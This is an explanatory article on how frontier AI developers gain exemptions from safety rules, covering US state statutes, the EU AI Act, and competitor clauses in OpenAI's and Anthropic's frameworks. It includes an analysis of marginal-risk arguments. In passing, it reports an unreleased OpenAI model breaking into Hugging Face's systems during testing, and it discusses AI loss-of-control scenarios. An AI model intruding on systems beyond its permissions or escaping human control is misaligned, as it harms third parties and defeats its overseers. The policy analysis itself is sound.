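# Exemptions from safety rules for frontier AI developers

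## What counts as an exemption, and from which rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on the safeguards it must have in place before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. One clause lets the company lower those safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions attached to the clause are met.

An exemption releases a particular actor, model or use from a safety rule that would otherwise apply to it or to others like it, much as an ambulance may pass a red light. Here, "safety rule" means any shared standard for limiting severe harm from AI, whether a legislature passed it or a company wrote it for itself. Developers of the most capable AI systems sometimes write exemptions into their own policies, benefit from limits that lawmakers set on what a law covers, or negotiate exemptions with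 governments. The practice is contentious because the safety rules are mainly meant for these few companies.

### Frontier developers and the rules they face

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the amount of computing in training instead. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that California and New York use the same two thresholds. It estimates that only a few companies now exceed both,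 but that the number could rise quickly by 2030.

These companies face four kinds of rule.

Statutes are the most binding rules, because a government can take violators to court. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act follow the same model. All three are law, but as of early December 2026 only California's is in effect. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two will follow on 1 January 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026). Illinois delays its heaviest duties, the published framework and a yearly outside audit, until 2028. No other state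 requires such an audit. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm just over the revenue threshold. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The fourth main statute is the European Union's AI Act. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that its safety requirements bind every frontier company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office gives it a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the American figure.

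A code of practice describes one accepted way to comply with a statute. A company may decline to sign the code, but it must still comply with the statute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and it will probably have to answer more requests for information than the signatories do. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the code in August 2026.

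Joint pledges bind companies only through reputation. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, in which sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul, later joined by four more, agreed to publish policies for evaluating and containing severe risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the twenty signatories had yet to publish one. In September 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

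The last kind is the safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which capabilities call for which safeguards. All twelve policies in METR's count include safeguards for releasing a model, while eight set conditions under which the company would halt development. On its own, such a policy is about as binding as any other public promise. But California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, and they face fines if they fail to follow it.

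OpenAI, however, keeps two documents. It designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that satisfies California's law and the EU code, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go further than the law. The clause about competitors is in the Preparedness Framework, so on paper OpenAI has given itself room to relax a different promise from the one that California enforces.

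The clause, which OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), may also change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the whole policy, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The announcement came after one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing, and after its upcoming Astra model came close to the policy's top threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing policy to Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*.

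### The missing federal statute

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI safety. Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports and testing before release, but Tam, in *United States*, noted in late November 2026 that none had become law. On 4 December, AP reported that advocates and industry leaders still wanted Congress to act. Democrats take control of Congress in 2027 and will likely press for legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points to interest in both parties, but also to a divided government that makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

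The federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, even as bills modelled on California's appeared in other states such as Michigan. An executive order of December 2025 set out to limit state AI laws that the White House considers onerous. In August 2026, KPMG could not yet tell whether the three frontier laws would be challenged under it. The administration has also intervened directly with developers. In June 2026 it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's strongest models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. No statute sets out who needs such a licence, so it is hard to tell who is exempt.

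ARI also complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. That seems a fair description of the American statutes, which mostly require a company to disclose its plan, follow it and report what goes wrong. It fits Europe less well, because the code's signatories must have security measures adequate to a stated goal. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the American approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. How much an exemption is worth depends on what the rule requires. A developer exempted from SB 53 would no longer have to publish its plan, follow it or report problems, but an exemption from a rule that required proof of safety would be worth much more.

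### Telling an exemption from its neighbours

A hypothetical rule helps to distinguish exemptions from things that resemble them. Suppose a country requires anyone who trains a model above a certain size to let an outside laboratory test it for thirty days before release. Two large developers, Halden and Orrin, train models above that size.

Now the legislature amends the rule so that it does not cover models made for hospitals. Halden can release its hospital model at once, while Orrin must wait thirty days to release a general model of the same size. This type of exemption is a scope exclusion, which lawmakers write into the definition of what a rule covers, so no one has to ask for it.

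Suppose instead that Halden releases a general model on day ten without permission. This is non-compliance because the duty still applied to Halden, and Halden owes the penalty for breaking it.

If the legislature cuts the test from thirty days to ten for everyone, Halden and Orrin may both release on day ten. This is a rule change rather than an exemption, because nobody is excused from a requirement that others must still meet.

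A start-up called Pike, whose models are a hundredth of the size, does not have to test them because it is below the threshold. If the danger comes with size, Pike was never in the situation the rule addresses. It would have to start testing if it grew past the threshold.

Finally, Halden might tell the regulator in writing that repairing a serious software flaw depends on early release. The regulator might agree to release on day ten for this one model, for six months, provided that the laboratory can keep testing after release. This is a waiver, an exemption that an authority grants on request, usually with conditions and an end date. Unlike a scope exclusion, a waiver must be requested, and the authority can refuse it.

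Real cases are harder to classify, and thresholds are the hardest. Unlike a computing threshold, a revenue threshold does not track what is supposed to make a model dangerous. Two companies could train identical models above 10²⁶ operations, one with $600 million in revenue and the other with $400 million, and Illinois will require a framework and an audit only from the company with more revenue. It still makes sense to count this as a threshold, because the same line applies to every firm and any firm can cross it, but someone who cares only about the risk from the model could reasonably call it an exemption for companies with less revenue.

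In company policies, an exemption can look the same as a change to the rule, because a safety framework binds only the company that wrote it. The difference is whether the rule remains in force afterwards. OpenAI would be changing the rule if it rewrote its framework to require weaker safeguards whatever its competitors did, but it would be exempting itself if it kept the rule and departed from it in one area because of what a competitor had done. Neither would be non-compliance, since its policy allows both, and all twelve policies that METR examined provide for their own revision. ARI charges that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments in the past two years, which roughly matches the distinction between changing a rule and claiming an exemption from it.

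In Illinois, a large developer that materially modifies its framework will have to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. On its face, that duty would not apply to a developer that only invokes a clause already in the framework, because the text has not changed.

### Routes and grounds

It is easy to confuse how a developer obtained an exemption with the reason someone gives for it. The table lists the main routes and grounds, again using the thirty-day test.

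| | Name | In the case of the thirty-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Self-granted | The test is Halden's own policy, and Halden skips it under a clause of that policy |
| Route | Written into scope | The legislature leaves hospital models out of the rule |
| Route | Exchanged | The regulator shortens the test, and Halden accepts inspections in return |
| Route | Left unenforced | The regulator knows that Halden skipped the test and does nothing |
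| Ground | Little added risk | "Orrin's model is already out, so ours changes little" |
| Ground | Necessity | "Waiting thirty days would do more harm than releasing now" |
| Ground | Equivalent protection | "We have passed a test abroad that is just as strict" |
| Ground | Greater trustworthiness | "Our record shows that we can handle this without the test" |
| Ground | National security | "The country's defence depends on our having this model" |

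OpenAI's clause lets the developer exempt itself on the ground that doing so adds little risk. Scope exclusions are common in statutes. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk, for instance, leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. Waivers with conditions are exchanges, as is a proposal in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill separate from the state's similarly named enacted law. The bill would shield a developer from liability for severe harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer would also satisfy that condition by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

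Unlike the other cases, non-enforcement begins as ordinary non-compliance. It becomes something like an exemption when the authority knows about a breach and decides to tolerate it. The developer then benefits as if it had been released from the rule, but less securely, because the authority can change its mind.

Any ground for an exemption can be used with any route to one. Based on a claim of equivalent protection, a legislature might write an exclusion, a regulator might grant a waiver, or a company might excuse itself. The route determines who had to be convinced and whether anyone outside the company could object. The ground is a factual claim, which can be true even if the only party that checked it stood to gain from the exemption.

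## Company policies that loosen when competitors do not follow the same rules

A developer can exempt itself through a competitor clause, a provision in its safety framework that makes its safeguards depend on what competitors do. In October 2025, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, found such clauses in at least six of thirteen published frameworks. The clauses differ considerably in what triggers them, who decides, and how much the public would learn.

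### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability could create new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and even while it is developing a Critical one.

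Section 4.3 of the framework lets OpenAI relax those requirements when another frontier developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, which would be difficult if the competitor had built the model but not released it. When OpenAI announced the clause, it mentioned only releases. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires only in the same area of capability, so a competitor's weak safeguards against hacking would not let OpenAI loosen its rules on biology. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this.

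OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, and the board may reverse a decision. Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree, so the main external check is publicity. A competitor that OpenAI accused of carelessness could publicly dispute OpenAI's account.

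OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective is weaker than it sounds, because they only have to be better than those of the developer that triggered the clause. If that developer had no safeguards, even poor ones would satisfy the promise. The main constraint is therefore the condition that the change add little to overall risk, and it is debatable how often another dangerous model would meet it.

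Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions in less visible ways. Whenever the advisory group assesses a model's safeguards, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This is part of the ordinary review under section 4.2, and the conditions in section 4.3 do not apply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but a slightly more lenient judgment would be much harder to spot than an announced change of safeguards.

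Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but under its 2025 framework would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. It is unclear how this would work in practice, because the framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and section 4.3 leaves open whether a competitor's release would lift the halt.

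OpenAI would still have to follow its legal-compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, with no exception for what competitors do. The document's top tier for hacking ability matches the Critical threshold almost word for word. The framework could therefore still require a safeguard that OpenAI's other policy allowed it to lower, although OpenAI also judges what level of risk is acceptable.

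The first test of the Critical rules came with Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and had begun to monitor the model wherever it acted as an agent. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that the company restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The company had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it during the rewrite.

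Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to seek an exemption. OpenAI did not mention section 4.3 in its August announcement and does not appear to have announced any adjustment under that section since. Because the section requires a public acknowledgement, this is decent evidence that OpenAI has not used it. OpenAI may still have made the less public comparison under section 4.2.

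### How Anthropic reversed its default

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause if its models were about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has always included an exception to its own rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor who was likely to cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, and whom AI could help to stop. Version 2.0, of October 2024, made the exception much broader. Even with no catastrophe near, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of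 its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought Anthropic had firmly promised to pause. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them. The misreading is understandable, since the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

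Companies also weaken their frameworks for reasons unrelated to competitors. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses these frameworks, found that some commitments had weakened between versions. Anthropic's revision of May 2025 is arguably an example. It removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard for the third safety level, ASL-3. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. The revision changed the rule itself, because it applied whether or not competitors were careful.

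Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, was a much bigger revision. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause and divided its safeguards into two groups. It would keep its existing ASL-3 protections, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, regardless of what anyone else did. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to advance these but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

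As Williams and Freund observe, the revision reversed the default for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high level and could lower it if competitors lagged behind. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors match it or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The revision did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Halden and Orrin, the two imaginary developers from the thirty-day test, illustrate the difference. Halden has a powerful new model and must decide how strictly to guard it.

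| What Halden knows about Orrin | Old default | New default |
|---|---|---|
| Orrin is clearly careless | Halden may lower its safeguards | Halden may keep its lower safeguards |
| Orrin is clearly careful | Halden keeps its high safeguards | Halden raises its safeguards |
| There is little evidence either way | Halden keeps its high safeguards | Halden may keep its lower safeguards |

The two defaults lead to different levels of protection only when Halden cannot tell how careful Orrin is. That may be the usual case. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to determine whether the conditions for stricter safeguards apply.

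### When Anthropic promises to wait

The current version is 3.4, of July 2026. Its Appendix A sets out three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour would affect Anthropic's own:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
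- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to do as well, but it will not necessarily delay.

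Suppose Anthropic and three competitors have equally capable models, and two of the competitors are careful but the third is careless. The first scenario does not apply because Anthropic has no lead. The second does not apply either, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. One careless company thus releases Anthropic from both promises to delay. This is presumably deliberate, since Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

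In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because Anthropic can change it at any time. That seems slightly unfair, because Anthropic does promise to delay in the first two scenarios. But the point about revisions is a good one, as Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026.

Some of those revisions affected when Appendix A would apply. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, a model crossed that threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes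 or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. A steady pace does not count as a doubling, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI's help.

In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

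This does not mean that Anthropic must now delay anything. The first scenario covers models that it "will imminently develop", so expecting to develop one soon could satisfy half of it. The other half still requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it was also considering another revision of the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models.

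### Going ahead when the overall risk is high

Version 3.4 also has a procedure for going ahead when the risk from AI is already high. It depends on the difference between absolute risk, the total risk that one model or all models together impose, and marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what already exists. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, but justify going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk.

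In that case, Anthropic must add an analysis to its Risk Report, a public assessment that it issues every three to six months. The company must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report. The Trust is a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

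A comparison with competitors can therefore be important enough to require the extra analysis but not the extra approval. The policy does not define a "major role", so management has some room to avoid a vote.

Anthropic requires more internal approval than OpenAI does, and a fuller explanation. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, must stay more protective than the competitor whose conduct it cites. Anthropic must instead keep at least its ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors do. Those protections might be much stronger than a careless competitor's, but Anthropic designed them for less capable models than the ones it expects to build.

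Anthropic does not seem to have needed this procedure yet. Its July policy says the feared situation, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". METR agreed with Anthropic that, on automated research, the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk. If the absolute risk is low, Anthropic does not need to argue that its share of the risk is small.

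### Comparisons inside the threshold

Google DeepMind adopted a position like Anthropic's a year before Anthropic did. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had no competitor clause. The February 2025 version presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This clause is much looser than OpenAI's because it names no triggering event and includes no promise to announce a change or to stay ahead of the least careful developer. That makes it easy to use, and outsiders would struggle to tell when the company had used it.

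Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 put the comparison with competitors into the threshold itself, rather than providing for safeguards to be lowered. Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, such as the release of a biological weapon, and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. Once a competitor's public model can enable the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model no longer does so uniquely. The strictest rule would then not apply to Meta's model, so the test resembles a scope exclusion.

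How much a competitor's release can loosen a company's policy depends on the baseline the policy uses to measure risk. OpenAI borrowed some of its criteria from Meta's framework, but its threshold for High biological capability measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic likewise suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons. With a fixed date, a competitor's release cannot make a new model look less dangerous than it is. If the baseline is the present world, each dangerous model that someone releases makes the test easier to pass.

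### The collective-action reason

The companies defend these clauses by citing a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all took precautions but each loses by acting alone. Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the risk from the whole industry. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it says, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

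OpenAI's reason for loosening its rules is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI argues that a competitor's careless release raises the baseline risk, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This reason applies only when a dangerous model already exists. Anthropic's reason is to keep a careful company at the frontier, which could justify continuing development before any competitor has done anything wrong. Anthropic's reason therefore supports a much broader exemption and requires more trust in the company that claims it.

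Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced version 3.0. It said that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for others to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to provide. On the last point it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. This is a good reason not to promise such security, but it has little to do with competitors, because Anthropic could not provide it alone even if every other developer were careful.

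Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They argue that if Anthropic had left the old promise in place and relied on the footnote, it would have been tempted to play down the risk its models added. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

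Events in 2026 suggest that a frontier developer can pause at least briefly even if its competitors do not. OpenAI interrupted its training in August without waiting for anyone else. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also decided to wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. In June it had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, but it attached no such condition to these steps.

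Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Chief executive Dario Amodei has written that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months. If so, a year's pause might well have the effect that Anthropic fears.

Another reply is that if competition prevents any developer from acting alone, the remedy is a rule that binds them all, and a company that excuses itself on this ground should push for one. Williams and Freund made this argument against Anthropic in March 2026, when its efforts to secure such a rule seemed to them to fall short of what its own reasoning required. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, had said that sufficient regulation did not look likely, but a company with Anthropic's influence can affect how likely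 it is.

Anthropic has since done more to encourage regulation. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before any frontier developer could use a new model to build the next one. This addresses part of the complaint. But under Anthropic's policy, if the company relied on marginal risk, it would have to report what it had done to encourage regulation, and it could proceed even if it had done very little. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's policy does not require such a report.

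## The argument that one more risky model adds little risk

OpenAI's competitor clause and the footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy both depend on an argument about marginal risk. It runs like this:

1. A competitor's model with the same dangerous capability is already available without comparable safeguards.
2. Anyone who would misuse our model can use the competitor's model instead.
3. Our safeguards therefore prevent little harm.
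4. We may therefore lower them.

The argument is intuitive. If one chemist in a town sells poison to anybody who asks, another will stop few poisoners by checking customers' identities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a model adds minimal risk if it only copies capabilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But according to the framework, most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

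The first two premises are factual claims that a company could get wrong. The third follows from them only if the harm comes from people who choose between models. The step to the fourth relies on the moral assumption that a company may skip a precaution that would make little difference by itself.

### Little risk compared with what?

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, so its size depends on which baseline is used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen (2025), describes two main types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers can also compare a new model with their own previous one, or with a single competitor's.

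Suppose novices trying to make a known biological weapon have a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2023. Halden's previous model would raise that to 4%, and Orrin's unguarded model, which is already public, would raise it to 6%. With Halden's new model, without its safeguards, their chance would be 7%.

| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | Added by Halden's new model |
|---|---|---|
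| Tools of 2023 | 1% | 6 percentage points |
| Halden's previous model | 4% | 3 percentage points |
| Orrin's model | 6% | 1 percentage point |

Whichever row Halden chooses, the novices end up with the same 7% chance. The top row best shows how dangerous this type of model is, while the bottom row, which the argument relies on, best shows what Halden's decision would change today. But once Halden has released its model, the next developer can use 7% as its baseline.

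There are decent reasons for using an up-to-date baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, because a developer is not responsible for attacks that would happen anyway. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own safety body, points out that a fixed baseline becomes outdated. If a new vaccine made a pathogen harmless, it would make little sense to keep treating help with that pathogen as catastrophic.

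Anthropic's original 2023 policy dealt with this neatly. It allowed the company to reclassify a model as less dangerous if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but it did not count information supplied by other companies' language models. This exclusion kept Anthropic from treating its own model as less dangerous because a competitor had been careless.

Few companies have been so precise. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the mixture of baselines as an unsolved problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the companies' policies, marked Google DeepMind down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

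### Checking the competitor's model

To use the argument honestly, Halden must establish several things about a model it did not build. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), breaks this task into three steps.

Halden must first confirm that Orrin's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold. This is hard even when a company is testing its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. Halden may have to judge Orrin's model from published test results that are incomplete or that exaggerate what the model can do.

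Next, Halden must confirm that Orrin lacks equivalent safeguards. Orrin may keep some safeguards secret, and others may be hard to detect from its model's behaviour. Two companies can reach the same level of protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards.

Finally, Halden must show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk, which requires deciding how large an increase is meaningful. The companies' frameworks do not explain how they would carry out any of these steps.

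If Halden were 80% sure of each of the three steps, and the steps were independent, it could be only about 51% sure of all three. Its mistakes would probably not be random, because Halden saves money if it overrates Orrin's capabilities or underrates Orrin's safeguards, which gives it a reason not to check carefully for either error.

Even if Halden gets all of this right, a would-be attacker might not simply switch to Orrin's model. Misuse risk stays constant only under certain conditions, and Williams and colleagues identify three:

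- **Awareness.** Attackers must know that Orrin's model can help them. If they do not, they may try a better-known model first, and Halden's weaker safeguards would then matter.
- **Low switching costs.** Attackers must be able to change models easily. This is often true, but an open-weight model can require hardware and technical skill that a chatbot does not.
- **No complementarities.** Attackers must gain nothing from using both models together. This condition is the least likely to hold, because Orrin's model might be better at planning an attack and Halden's at fixing whatever goes wrong.

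The second premise is probably close to true for a skilled hacking group, which would find and run the best unguarded model fairly quickly. It is weaker for novices, who are the least likely to know which model to use or how to run it. This matters because OpenAI's High threshold for biology is largely about novices.

### Accidents and loss of control

Many harms do not involve an attacker. Suppose one in a million users of an unguarded model comes to serious harm by following its medical advice. If Orrin's model has 50 million users, about 50 of them will be harmed. If Halden drops its own safeguards and has 200 million users, about 200 more people will be harmed. Orrin's lack of safeguards does not reduce that number, because the people harmed by Halden's model were not seeking bad advice and would not have gone to Orrin for it.

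The argument is also hard to apply to loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human control and acts against human interests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates most risks by working out how often the harm would occur without language models and then adding their effect, but it notes that a loss-of-control scenario has no such baseline.

Suppose Orrin's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in this way, and Halden's has an independent 1% chance. The chance that neither does is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so Halden's model nearly doubles the total risk, from 1% to 1.99%.

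A different set of numbers seems to give the opposite answer. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe by then, and whoever gets there first settles humanity's fate. The risk rises with the number of developers as follows:

| Developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
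|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 percentage points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 percentage points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 percentage points |

The third developer is as reckless as the first but adds only 2.88 points.

Both calculations are correct. If the risks are independent, the risk a developer adds is its own chance of causing the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that nobody else would have caused it. In the 1% case, the second factor is 99%, so Halden adds almost its whole risk. In the 80% case, there is only a 4% chance that neither of the other two builds the system, so the third adds little risk. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined because it has more causes than it needs, and removing one would hardly make it less likely.

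This makes overdetermination an odd excuse, because it is strongest when catastrophe is already nearly certain. If the other two developers each had only a 10% chance of building the system, the third would add 58 percentage points of risk, even though its own conduct was the same. The excuse is also awkward for a company that considers its own models low-risk, as Anthropic did in July. If its competitors' models are no riskier, the industry is closer to the 1% case, and each model adds nearly its full risk to the total.

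Treating the models' failures as independent is a simplification, because developers use similar methods and one hidden flaw could affect every model. If Halden's model would fail only when Orrin's did, it would add nothing to the chance of a catastrophe. But Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, which would raise the total risk above 1.99%.

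It also matters whether the harm can happen more than once. Unlike extinction, pandemics can recur, so a third careless developer could cause one even if the first two already had.

### When each developer points to the other

The argument becomes circular when two developers use it at the same time. Suppose Halden and Orrin both have strong safeguards, but each drops them because it expects the other to do so. Each can then say, correctly, that restoring its safeguards alone would prevent little harm. Yet if both had kept their safeguards, they would have prevented the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of this outcome if companies count the models they expect from competitors as part of the baseline.

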